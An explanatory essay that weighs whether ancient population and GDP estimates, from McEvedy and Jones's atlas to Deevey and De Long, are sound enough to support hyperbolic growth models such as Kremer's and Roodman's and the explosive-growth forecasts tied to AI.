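# Are ancient population and GDP estimates reliable enough to support explosive-growth models?

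## How the models turn population history into a forecast

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for prices. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. On a conventional view, growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less during this century, as population levels off and poor countries finish catching up. Some forecasters think artificial intelligence could instead push growth above 30% a year, fast enough to double the world economy in under three years. Tom Davidson's report on the subject uses 30% as the threshold for "explosive growth".

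Part of the case for explosive growth is historical. The larger the human economy became, the faster it grew, and in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) asks what would follow if that continued. If the pattern is real, the fairly steady growth of the last two centuries looks like the exception, and another acceleration would fit the record. If it isn't, a forecast of 30% growth has to rest on arguments about AI alone. But the pattern is based partly on estimates of population and output going back to 10,000 BCE, and in some cases to a million years ago, and for nearly all of that time nobody measured either. Whether such estimates can support a forecast depends on how the models use them, which takes a little mathematics to explain.

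### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays constant. Savings at 3% interest double about every 23 years, whether the account holds a hundred dollars or a million. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises with size. One equation covers both:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the size of whatever is growing (people or GWP), s is a constant that sets the overall pace, and B, the scale exponent, sets how strongly the growth rate responds to size. If B = 0, the growth rate doesn't depend on size, and growth is exponential. If B is above 0, growth is hyperbolic. At B = 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

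Now suppose that one doubling takes T years. The next doubling starts from twice the size, so at every stage the growth rate is 2^B times what it was at the same stage of the doubling before. It therefore takes only 2^(−B) times as long. The doubling after that shrinks by the same factor again, and all of them together, the first included, take

T + T × 2^(−B) + T × 2^(−2B) + … = T / (1 − 2^(−B))

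For B = 1, the sum is 2T. For B = 0.55, Roodman's estimate for GWP, it is about 3.2T. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so the formula reaches infinity at a definite date, called the singularity.

Nobody who uses these formulas expects infinite output. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind the essay, Roodman (2020) suggests treating the result as a sign that output might greatly increase, most plausibly because of AI, or that the human system might collapse.

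If T is the 19 years from 2000 to 2019 and B = 0.55, the next three doublings take about 13, 9 and 6 years, and the singularity falls around 2060. Roodman's fitted model has an earlier median date, 2047, because recent growth has run below the curve that fits the whole series. If B = 0, there is no singularity. B is hard to estimate from a short record, because measuring how growth responds to size requires a wide range of sizes. The ancient data are attractive because they provide that range. On the usual estimates, world population rose about 750-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1960.

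### The 1960 forecast and what happened

In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot first drew attention to how well this equation fits. They argued that crowding slows growth in animal populations because animals compete, but that humans can communicate and act together against nature, so more people might mean faster growth.

They gathered 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted a curve by least squares. In the fitted curve, population equals 179 billion divided by the 0.99 power of the years remaining until the singularity, so B is about 1.01 in the notation used here. The fit put the singularity at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, and they announced the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that the choice of day was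 a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

The curve fit the 24 estimates closely, with a root mean square error of only about 7%, and the three engineers calculated that someone using the population evidence of Napoleon's day could have predicted the date to within 30 years. But the 7% measures the curve's distance from the estimates they had collected, and those estimates could themselves be wrong. Their formula gives about 95 million people for the year 1, while the series that the economist Michael Kremer used three decades later gives 170 million.

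The date has now passed. World population is about 8.3 billion and is growing by 0.83% a year, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under the 1960 formula, the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The growth rate instead peaked in 1963 at just over 2% and had fallen below 1% by 2020, according to UN figures reported in Ortiz-Ospina's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (2026). The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak in the mid-2080s at around 10.3 billion.

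The forecast stayed close to the actual population long after the growth rate began to fall. The formula gives about 4 billion people for 1980, when the true figure was nearer 4.45 billion. As late as 1987, Umpleby published a piece in *Science* titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Population had grown faster than the formula predicted in the 1960s (2% a year against about 1.6%), building a lead that took decades to disappear. By the 1980s the formula required growth of about 2.4% a year, but actual growth was 1.8%. The historian Alan MacEachern also told Gibbs that the failure became visible around 1993. A curve can therefore match the level of a series for a generation after the mechanism behind it has stopped working, so a close fit is not enough to show that the mechanism still holds.

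Von Foerster and his colleagues had called for families of just over two children, and thought that society would need some control mechanism to get there. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads this as the real point of the 1960 paper. Fertility did fall, from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–20. Roodman observes that growth in total economic activity has slowed less than population growth, which is one reason the newer forecasts track GWP. The 1960 equation can't explain why population and output moved together for so long and then diverged, because it contains no economics.

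### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied the economics. The model begins with production on a fixed amount of land:

output = A × p^α

A is the level of technology and p is population. The exponent α is below 1 because each additional worker on the same land adds less output than the last. Kremer puts land's share of output, 1 − α, at about a third on a generous estimate, so α is about 2/3. Output per person is then A × p^(α−1), which rises as technology improves and falls as population grows.

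The next assumption, from Malthus, is that population grows when income per person is above some subsistence level and shrinks when it is below. Kremer simplifies this by assuming that population adjusts instantly, so income per person stays at the subsistence level and population is whatever the technology can support. With α = 2/3, population is then proportional to the cube of A, so doubling A supports eight times as many people at the same income per person.

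Economists call an economy of this kind Malthusian. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) gives the standard statement of the theory, which is that before industry, better technology raised incomes only temporarily and eventually produced a larger but not significantly richer population. Both the model and its GWP data depend on this assumption. Roodman's GWP figure for 10,000 BCE, $1.6 billion, is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each. Before about 1800, a GWP series is mostly a series of population estimates converted to dollars.

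The remaining piece is ideas. An invention costs the same to make whether ten people use it or ten million. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, so twice the people produce twice the ideas:

growth rate of A = g × p

where g is research productivity per person. Since population goes as the cube of technology, it grows three times as fast as technology does, or 1/(1 − α) times in general. Substituting gives

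growth rate of p = [g / (1 − α)] × p

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1. More people produce more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the output becomes more people.

The step about ideas makes a strong assumption, that each idea improves technology by a fixed *percentage*. This implies that an inventor with a printing press and steel tools adds far more, in absolute terms, than one with stone tools. If new ideas do not build on old ones in this way, and each adds only a fixed amount, the growth rate of A is g × p / A. In the Malthusian world A is proportional to p^(1−α), so the growth rate of population becomes proportional to p divided by p^(1−α), which is p^α, or roughly p^(2/3). Growth still accelerates, but less strongly. Doubling the population now raises its growth rate by 59% instead of 100%, and the doublings together take 2.7T instead of 2T.

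Kremer borrows a parameter φ from the economist Charles Jones to measure how much existing technology helps in finding more. It is 1 in the simple model, 0 when each idea adds a fixed amount, and negative when ideas get harder to find. The exponent becomes B = 1 − (1 − α)(1 − φ). If land's share, 1 − α, is one third, B reaches zero at φ = −2 and hyperbolic growth disappears. Roodman notes that a 2020 study of American research productivity by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues implies a φ of −2.1, which would make B very slightly negative. But Kremer points out that land's share might be only a tenth once capital enters the production equation, and the same φ would then leave B at about 0.7. It is also far from obvious that modern laboratories are a guide to how Bronze Age farmers improved their ploughs. The theory therefore makes hyperbolic growth natural without guaranteeing it, and whether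 it happened has to be judged from the historical data.

### What the regression found

Kremer compiled a population series covering one million BCE to 1990, mostly from later scholars' reconstructions. The table shows some dates from this series, and the table's last column gives a calculated growth rate for each population, assuming it was always proportional to population at the 1960s ratio.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year until the next date in Kremer's series | Growth per year if proportional to population |
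|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.0027% |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.034% | 0.0033% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.14% | 0.033% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.056% | 0.11% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.18% |
| 1300 | 360 | −0.03% | 0.24% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.28% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.60% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 3.0% |

For a rule with one adjustable number, it fits impressively well in 1000, 1500 and 1800. The Black Death accounts for the miss in 1300. The rule does worse further back, and is off by a factor of ten in 5000 BCE. But these early errors are only a few hundredths to a tenth of a percentage point, and an ordinary regression depends on the absolute size of errors. The ancient rows therefore have little influence on the result unless the analyst gives the long early intervals extra weight.

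Kremer estimated the exponent, B, from the data. His best-known result uses the 35 growth rates up to 1960, with longer intervals weighted more heavily, and gives B = 1.22 with a standard error of 0.11. He stopped at 1960 because the later slowdown might reflect the shift to smaller families. Including the years up to 1980 lowers the estimate to 1.03. Without the weights, the estimate is 0.91 for the series ending in 1960 and 1.43 for the one ending in 1980. Kremer advised taking these figures "with a grain of salt", since a fairly wide range of exponents fits the data almost equally well.

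The spread in the estimated exponents has a limited effect on the forecast. An exponent of 0.91 puts the singularity 2.1T from the start of a doubling, and one of 1.43 puts it at 1.6T. All four estimates are also many standard errors above zero, so if the population figures are roughly right, growth was not exponential at a constant rate. But a history with one sharp jump would also fail the constant-growth test, so the regression alone cannot show that a single exponent held throughout history. Kremer had a second line of evidence, a comparison of regions that rising seas had cut off from one another.

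Kremer's model explains why the 1960 forecast failed. As population rises, technology improves faster and faster, until births can no longer keep up. Income per person then climbs above subsistence, richer families have fewer children, and population growth falls. Kremer was writing three decades after population growth peaked, so this is more an explanation than a successful prediction. In the model, the forecast failed because extra output stopped leading to more people. The AI forecasts depend on machines doing the inventing instead, so that extra output can again produce more inventors without more births.

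In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel doubts that the premodern numbers can show an accelerating trend at all, and several economic historians share his doubt. Roodman and the AI researcher Paul Christiano defend the pattern, arguing that growth has sped up too much over the whole period for errors in those numbers to erase it.

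## The case that the ancient estimates are too weak

Nearly all of the 38 rows in Kremer's population table come from three sources. The figures for the years before 10,000 BCE come from a 1960 *Scientific American* article by the ecologist Edward Deevey. Those from 10,000 BCE to 1900 come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), and most of the later ones come from the United Nations. Critics argue that the first two sources contain very little measurement and that most rival datasets are copied from them.

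### Where the population figures come from

Deevey assumed that the area people occupied had grown constantly for a million years and that population density had risen too. Birchenall (2007), in *Population and Technology*, points out that these two assumptions produce accelerating growth by construction. The second assumption is also doubtful, because studies of recent hunter-gatherers suggest that density fell as people spread from the tropics into cooler regions. Deevey later called his article "not very professional".

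Deevey and the atlas also disagree about 10,000 BCE. Deevey's estimate is higher than the atlas's 4 million, so Kremer calculated growth over the previous 15,000 years from Deevey's numbers alone, which gives 0.0031% a year. Using Deevey's figure for 25,000 BCE and the atlas's for 10,000 BCE would have given 0.0012%.

McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. He and Jones were frank about their methods: "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." For dates before 10,000 BCE, they reasoned partly from the density of living gorilla populations, according to Newberry (2023) in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*. Their regional estimates start only around 400 BCE. As far as Garfinkel could tell in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Kremer's numbers for 10,000 to 400 BCE all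 come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Those numbers fill seven rows of the table and show the population rising from 4 million to 100 million.

Other scholars arrive at similar totals, but De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, remarks that this shows only that the estimates agree, not that they are correct. Newberry traced who had borrowed from whom. The economist Angus Maddison, whose figures many growth economists use, filled gaps with the atlas and relied on it heavily for everything before 1500. HYDE 3.2, a 2017 database of past population and land use, is "essentially identical" to the atlas before the mid-20th century, apart from some local additions. McEvedy and Jones themselves relied on work from decades earlier, especially a 1948 study of medieval Britain. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) reused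 Kremer's population figures in another model of long-run growth.

Kremer checked the result against three other datasets and found that growth rose with population in all of them, but these checks are weaker than they look. One dataset was Deevey's, with its built-in acceleration. Another was by the economist Colin Clark. The demographer John Durand graded most of Clark's estimates D, meaning they rested on an assumed rate of population growth, so a regression on them mostly recovers Clark's assumptions about growth. The third was Durand's own compilation of earlier estimates, which gave Kremer only five observations.

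Kremer also responded to the worry about circularity. He argued that if McEvedy and Jones had any model in mind, it was one in which population jumps after a great invention and then levels off. He added that if they filled gaps by assuming constant percentage growth, hyperbolic growth would be harder to find. The atlas supports this second point, because McEvedy and Jones defended their total for the year 1 partly on the grounds that it fitted an "exponentially rising curve". So Deevey's assumptions favour acceleration, while those in the atlas probably work against it. Both sets of estimates partly reflect what the people who made them expected to see.

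### Turning people into output

Estimating gross world product (GWP) also requires an estimate of income per person, which is even harder to find for ancient times. If a researcher assumes a subsistence level, like the $400 behind Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE, any acceleration in GWP comes from the population estimates and adds no evidence beyond them.

De Long tried to do better by inferring income from population growth. Between 1820 and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person worldwide, in 1990 dollars. De Long treated this as the Malthusian link between income and population growth, and used it to estimate earlier incomes from the growth rates in Kremer's table. For 10,000 BCE, when growth was close to zero, this method gives $344 per person, or $1.38 billion for the world.

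Kremer's model assumes that income determines population growth, so a GWP series that already contains this assumption can't be used to test it. Errors in the population figures also enter the series twice, since anyone who overestimates how fast a population grew will overestimate both its later size and the income inferred from its growth.

De Long published two other versions. His preferred one multiplies the growth in income since 1800 by four, because about three-quarters of today's spending goes on kinds of goods that didn't exist then. He called the adjustment somewhat arbitrary. It cuts estimated output in 10,000 BCE to $0.37 billion and raises growth between 1800 and 1990 from 42-fold to 157-fold. The other version follows Maddison in holding income at subsistence level until 1500, and puts output in 10,000 BCE at $0.46 billion. Newberry rejects this version because it assumes most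 of the answer, and prefers the one without the new-goods adjustment.

The choice matters less than it seems to for the period before 1500. In the version Newberry prefers, output grew about 158-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1500, while population grew 106-fold and income per person 1.5-fold. The ancient part of a GWP series is therefore about as reliable as the atlas. According to Open Philanthropy, Robin Hanson, the first economist to study growth in output over such a long span, relied mainly on De Long's numbers.

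### Guinnane's audit of the atlas

Guinnane, an economic historian at Yale, examines the atlas in detail in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021). He mainly criticizes research that compares countries, so some of his objections matter more than others for a world total.

The most basic objection is that many entries are guesses. McEvedy and Jones gave figures for the Maghreb before the 19th century even though they wrote that there was nothing to base them on. For Burma, they cite a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet their estimates go back to 400 BCE. The numbers also look invented. In 35% of countries, the population exactly doubles between the years 1 and 1000, and in 63% the percentage change is a multiple of 50. The estimates are poor even for England, which has unusually good parish records. The atlas shows England's population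 growing by 0.26% a year between 1650 and 1700, whereas the demographers Wrigley and Schofield, working from births and deaths, found a slight decline.

Guesses affect world totals too, though less than they affect a typical country. If the errors were unrelated, overestimates for some countries would offset underestimates for others. A few large populations also dominate the sum. On the atlas's figures, China had 115 million of the world's 360 million people in 1200, and both China and Rome took censuses. But McEvedy and Jones often gave one country the growth of another, and errors copied this way add up instead of cancelling. They assumed that Afghanistan had half of Iran's population in every year before 1900, and gave Kenya and Uganda identical populations until 1800.

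McEvedy and Jones often inferred a region's population from their idea of its economy. For example, they based Poland's early population on "likely" densities. Maddison then chose their African figures over older ones because they assumed "a more dynamic growth process", with no independent evidence about African economies. Economists who use population as a stand-in for prosperity may therefore be measuring McEvedy and Jones's opinions about prosperity. This problem applies fully to the world totals. It is especially awkward for Kremer's theory that technology determined population, if the population figures came from a judgment about technology.

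Guinnane also objects that rounding makes the size of the errors in McEvedy and Jones's figures depend on the size of the population. They rounded small populations to the nearest 100,000 and those above 100 million to the nearest 5 million. Economists often assume that measurement errors are random and unrelated to the true value, because they know how such errors affect a regression. Rounding can matter a lot for a small country. Portugal's population appears to grow by 39% between 1400 and 1500, but the unrounded increase could be anything from under 20% to about 60%.

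For the world as a whole, rounding is a minor problem. It could put a total of 190 million off by 2.5 million, or 1.3%. It does make growth over short intervals less certain. Kremer's table has 190 million people in both 200 and 400, but the true growth rate between those years could be anywhere from about -0.013% to 0.013% a year. These rounding errors are still small compared with the possible errors in the guesses themselves.

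Finally, Guinnane criticises economists who split the atlas's regions into modern countries. McEvedy and Jones divided Africa into only 12 regions, from which later researchers produced around 50 countries. Countries cut from the same region all have the same growth rate, so the extra rows add no information. Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian found that the potato raised population in the Old World, but their result was no longer statistically significant when Guinnane dropped the African countries created this way. Splitting a region doesn't change its total, so this objection doesn't apply to Kremer's world series. It does partly apply to the Malthusian assumption, which Ashraf and Galor tested with country figures from the atlas. Guinnane reports that without the split regions, the size of their estimated effect changes dramatically, although it remains significant.

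### How far apart the experts are

Population estimates for North America before European contact vary widely. Guinnane notes that early 20th-century figures for the area north of Mexico ranged from 1.2 million to 18 million. Later work narrowed this to between 1.2 million and 6.1 million, still a fivefold range. Maddison more than doubled the atlas's estimate for the territory of the United States in 1500 and doubled its estimate for Peru in 1000.

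These disputes involve a modest share of the world's population. Kremer's figure for the Americas around 1500 is 14 million, which he acknowledged was at the low end. If the true number was three times as high, the world total would rise from 425 million to 453 million, or by less than 7%.

Population estimates are less certain for earlier periods. For around 5000 BCE, De Long found one dissenting estimate, by Kenneth Blaxter, of about 40 million people, eight times the usual figure of 5 million. HYDE's compilers put their uncertainty at 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 95% for 10,000 BCE, and Newberry reports that they also give a second range twice as wide. Applying the narrower range to the atlas's estimate of 170 million for the year 1 gives about 43 million to 298 million. The ranges are based partly on the compilers' judgment, so they aren't statistical confidence intervals.

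### Does growth accelerate before 1750?

Garfinkel asked whether the atlas's premodern numbers would show hyperbolic growth if they were accurate. He ran a regression that estimates B from data starting in 10,000 BCE, adding one later date at a time. In the simplest version, B isn't clearly above 0 until about 1750. With data up to 1700, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This excludes Kremer's value of 1 but is consistent with both exponential growth and fairly strong acceleration, since the upper end is close to the 0.55 that Roodman estimated for GWP.

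The intervals between dates range from 50 to 5,000 years, and there is a good argument for giving more weight to the long ones, where short-term disturbances average out. When Garfinkel did this, B was significantly above 0 for most of the period, though still below 1. But this result depended mostly on one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. It covers more than two-fifths of the time between 10,000 BCE and 1700, and in it the population grows only from 4 million to 5 million. Without it, B again isn't clearly positive until around the Industrial Revolution.

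So the best premodern evidence for acceleration in these data depends heavily on two numbers from the speculative paragraph. With Blaxter's estimate of 40 million people for 5000 BCE, growth in that first interval would be about 0.046% a year instead of 0.0045%, close to the rate in Kremer's table for the first two centuries CE.

Kremer had reached a different conclusion. In his weighted regression, population significantly predicted growth at every date after 4000 BCE. But his sample begins a million years ago, so it includes Deevey's figures. Birchenall also used the long series and found that the result depends on where the data end. Data ending in 200 BCE are compatible with hyperbolic growth, and extending that trend would bring the world to its present population by about the year 1000. Data ending in 1500 show no sign of hyperbolic growth, and the projected population for 2000 is below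 1 billion. Because overlapping data give such different forecasts, the relationship is not a stable basis for extrapolation.

Adding the modern data makes B clearly positive, but a single jump in the growth rate would have the same effect. Garfinkel's example is a population that doesn't grow before 1700 and grows by 2% a year afterwards. Growth is zero whenever the population is small and 2% whenever it is large, so the regression finds B significantly above 0. Birchenall similarly found that three constant rates fit the historical series remarkably well: 0.0004% a year until 10,000 years ago, 0.05% from then until 300 years ago, and 0.7% since. Roodman disputes what Garfinkel's example proves, because a proper statistical test would also use the pattern of the errors.

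McEvedy and Jones apparently believed that population had grown at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages, and adjusted at least one total to fit. Garfinkel's regressions on their data may have failed to reject exponential growth because the data reflect that belief. Garfinkel put little weight on the results in either direction because he thought the data were too poor. His main conclusion was that we are largely ignorant of premodern growth rates, which is easier to defend than the claim that growth was exponential.

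### Genes and radiocarbon

Researchers can estimate past populations without the atlas by looking for physical traces. An early draft of Garfinkel's essay used genetic studies, which estimate population from the variety in people's DNA. Large populations accumulate more mutations and lose fewer of them by chance, so greater diversity suggests more ancestors.

But geneticists estimate the *effective* population size, which is roughly the size of an idealised, randomly mating population with the same genetic diversity. For humans this is only around 10,000. A commenter on Garfinkel's essay explained that effective population size can fall while the actual population rises. If one group with better farming wipes out another and takes its land, there may soon be more people but less diversity. Garfinkel agreed that researchers probably couldn't learn much about total population growth from the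 genetic data.

The same objection weakens one of Birchenall's arguments. He cites genetic estimates that 73% of people lived in Africa before farming, and notes that Africa was the last of several regions to invent agriculture. If more people meant more ideas, Africa should have invented it early. But the 73% is again a share of effective population, and Africa's share of actual people could have been quite different.

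Radiocarbon dates are more promising. Archaeologists date charcoal, bones, nutshells and other remains from a region and count how many fall in each period, assuming that more people leave more remains. Using more than 3,500 dates from North America, Brian Codding and Elic Weitzel found that the population of the continent's east nearly doubled around 6,900 years ago and kept growing rapidly until 5,200 years ago (Archaeology, *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication*, 2016). People there domesticated plants only around 5,000 years ago, after the boom.

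Bursts like this are common in the studies that Garfinkel reviewed. In China and elsewhere, populations typically surged within a few thousand years and then leveled off or declined. Growth over the periods containing these surges was often about as fast as standard estimates of growth for the years 1 to 1500. This pattern is hard to reconcile with growth that sped up steadily as population rose, although a regional burst can disappear in a global average.

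Forager populations could apparently grow as fast as farming populations. Archaeology's *Analysis Suggests Farming Not Responsible for Population Boom* reports that hunter-gatherers in Wyoming and Colorado increased by 0.041% a year over the long term, about the same rate as European farmers of the time. Robert Kelly, one of the researchers, suggested that climate or biology regulated population growth for most of the past 12,000 years. At 0.041% a year, a population grows nearly eightfold in 5,000 years, while the atlas has the world population growing by a quarter between 10,000 and 5000 BCE.

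Radiocarbon series have serious problems too. Old remains decay or wash away, which makes early populations look too small and growth too fast, and researchers have to estimate a correction. Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, doubted that the method could track growth through a change in how people lived, since farmers leave different remains from foragers. He also pointed out that the supposed turning point, the start of "intensive agriculture", came at a different time in each series, and said the term might just be a label for whenever growth took off. Garfinkel conceded this was possible. He had read the patterns off published graphs without doing his own statistical analysis, and gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data were useless for choosing between steady acceleration and a one-time transition.

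He expected a more rigorous analysis, a master's thesis by his collaborator Alex Lintz, to supersede his own. Lintz found a few jumps and a lot of stagnation, including thousands of years of it in China after farming began, with no clear long-run pattern until the past few centuries. Lintz warned that he had rushed much of the work and that it still contained errors, most of which he thought were minor.

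## The case that acceleration survives the errors

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel sometimes tests whether B equals 1, as Kremer found, and sometimes whether B is above 0. Roodman objects, in the discussion attached to the essay, that only B > 0 matters for a singularity. He points out that rejecting B = 1 refutes Kremer's version of hyperbolic growth but not the others, including his own, in which B is about 0.55. At that value, doubling the economy raises its growth rate by 46%, instead of the 100% at B = 1, and there is still a singularity.

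Garfinkel called this "a completely valid criticism". He had started with B = 1 and only partly rewritten the essay, so he judged the atlas figures against B > 0 and the radiocarbon series against B = 1. Growth at B = 1 looks different enough from exponential growth on a radiocarbon graph that one can roughly tell them apart by eye. Roodman's 0.55 is about halfway between the two, so the radiocarbon evidence counts mainly against Kremer.

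A forecast about this century, though, depends on the size of B as well as its sign. If the last doubling took 19 years, B = 0.1 puts the singularity near 2280, while B = 0.55 puts it near 2060.

### Roodman's model

Roodman wrote his technical paper in June 2020, using data through 2019, and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. He wanted to fix a flaw in Kremer's regression, which treats growth over each interval as the formula's prediction plus a separate error. The effects of a shock can last into later intervals. A plague shrinks the economy, and if growth depends on size, the smaller economy then grows more slowly. Over a gap of 5,000 years, these effects compound in ways that an ordinary error term can't represent.

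Roodman therefore lets shocks arrive continuously and feed into later growth. Informally, his equation is

growth rate = s × GWP^B + δ + random shock

The first term is the hyperbolic formula. The constant δ allows for steady decay, such as lost knowledge or worn-out capital. Roodman then finds the values of s, B, δ and the typical shock size that make each GWP figure most probable, given the figure before it.

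Roodman simulated twenty histories starting from the GWP of 10,000 BCE. In one, the economy exploded by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hadn't by 5000 CE. Actual GWP mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of a much larger set of simulations.

Roodman's preferred fit gives B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from actual GWP in 2019, it puts the median date of the singularity at 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The model gives a 50% chance of 30% annual growth by 2043, according to Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*.

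The 16 years measure how precisely the data determine the median, assuming the model has the right structure. Christiano defends the acceleration but doesn't trust the dates, and he says Roodman doesn't either. The model treats successive doublings as independent, but stagnation is more likely after a stagnant period, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The fitted model is another reason for caution. For an economy the size of 2019's, it implies expected growth of about 7% a year, roughly twice the actual rate. It also implies random shocks with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points a year, but annual growth in Roodman's series has stayed between about −1% and 7% since 1950. Roodman chose the form of the shocks partly because it keeps the equations solvable, and he warns that this form may misrepresent how random history was.

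### What the robustness checks test

For population, Roodman uses the atlas up to 1400 and Maddison's figures from 1500. For income per person, he takes Maddison's estimates for the years 1 and 1000 and from 1500 onwards, and assumes it was at subsistence level in 10,000 BCE. Between those early dates he assumes that income rose and fell with population. The series therefore shows income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death raised average incomes in Europe.

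Roodman gives the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones, to reflect their uncertainty. He also repeated the analysis with different data:

| Version | B | Median singularity | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred: from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 | |
| Start in 1 million BCE | 0.63 | 2041 | Adds even weaker data |
| Use annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | Modern data only |
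| Lower the early figures | 0.49 | 2050 | Early figures all too high |
| Raise the early figures | 0.62 | 2043 | Early figures all too low |
| Stop in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 | Modern data only |
| Stop in 2000, with De Long's GWP series | 0.52 | 2022 | Mainly the income estimates |
| World population instead of GWP | 0.56 | 2175 | Reuses the same population figures |
| French GDP per person | 0.95 | 2065 | Partly separate evidence |

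The rows that lower and raise the early figures deal most directly with bad ancient data. Roodman changed each figure according to its uncertainty. In the upward version, he multiplied GWP by about 2.7 for 10,000 BCE, 2.1 for the year 1 and 1.3 for 1700. These large errors move the singularity by only four years.

But the adjustments all go in the same direction and shrink smoothly towards the present, so they preserve most of the curve's shape. Even after the upward adjustment, GWP grows by 0.036% a year before the year 1 and by 0.066% a year from then until 1700. The test doesn't cover the case where only the year 1 figure is too low, which could make growth appear to accelerate when it didn't.

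Errors shared by the whole series are even harder to test. If every figure were too low by the same percentage, the growth rates and B would not change. A mistaken belief about the overall pattern of history is more dangerous if it influenced the atlas's figures, because switching to a dataset copied from the atlas can't reveal the mistake. De Long's series has the same weakness, so substituting it mainly tests the income estimates.

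Roodman considered fitting the model to separate regions, which could have provided independent tests. But Eurasia dominates the world total, and he judged the record for the Americas before European contact too short and uncertain.

The French series is the closest thing to independent evidence. From 1280 on, it uses wages and prices from documents such as the records of work on Chartres Cathedral. But its two earliest values rely on the same assumed subsistence income as the world series. The model also fits the French series poorly. When Roodman started the fitted model from 10,000 BCE, the median simulated path exploded around 6700 BCE.

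The treatment of recent data affects the forecast date more than any change to the early GWP figures. Using annual figures after 1950 delays the projected singularity by 26 years. Roodman prefers one figure per decade because short-term ups and downs in annual data could hide the long-run trend. The median date was 2031 with data only up to 2000. Adding the next 19 years, when growth was slower than the formula predicted, pushed it back by 16 years. With De Long's series, the median date was 2022, which has already passed.

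All of these estimates use data up to at least 2000, so they can't show whether growth was already accelerating before the Industrial Revolution.

### Christiano's arithmetic

Christiano approaches that question with a much simpler calculation. He thinks regressions on growth rates between neighbouring dates are too sensitive to noise, and prefers to compare two long periods. Roodman's GWP series shows the economy growing fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. The 10,000 years before that were 5.9 times as long, so at the same growth rate the economy would have grown by a factor of 5^5.9, or about 13,000.

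If growth had not sped up, population would have grown 13,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and the year 1. To reach 170 million by the year 1, it would have started from only about 13,000 people. Nobody estimates anything close to that, and Roodman's series shows 49-fold growth. Christiano accepts that the early numbers are uncertain, but not by that much, so growth must have sped up.

The argument is weaker if the later period ends in 1500. Christiano says that anyone who believes in two separate revolutions has to date the start of the second to about then. In Kremer's table, population is 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. It therefore grew 42.5-fold in the first 10,000 years and 2.5-fold in the next 1,500, a rate that would produce about 450-fold growth in 10,000 years. That is still a clear acceleration, but it depends heavily on the figure for the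 year 1. Christiano notes that if population only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, that rate would imply about 100-fold growth over the earlier 10,000 years, which is much easier to believe.

A higher population estimate for the year 1 implies faster growth before that date and slower growth after it. The table uses Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE, 1500 and 1700 and changes only the figure for the year 1.

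| Population in the year 1 | Annual growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Annual growth, 1 to 1500 | Annual growth, 1 to 1700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.061% | 0.075% |
| 230 million | 0.041% | 0.041% | 0.057% |
| 300 million | 0.043% | 0.023% | 0.042% |

If the world had about 230 million people in the year 1, 36% more than Kremer's figure, the acceleration before 1500 disappears. If it had 300 million, growth slows after the year 1, even if the comparison runs to 1700. Smaller errors in two figures can also remove the acceleration together. With 200 million people in the year 1 and 360 million in 1500, the average growth rate is the same before and after the year 1. The figure for 10,000 BCE matters much less, because it would have to fall from 4 million to about 380,000 to remove the acceleration by itself.

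An error of 36% seems plausible, because 230 million people in the year 1 is well within the range that specialists have considered. Roodman reports that published estimates for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, but most of them share sources. HYDE's range for the year 1 extends to about 298 million. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the demographer Carl Haub estimated in 1995 that the world may have held about 300 million people in that year. Haub also thought that population grew more slowly between then and 1650 than over the previous 8,000 years.

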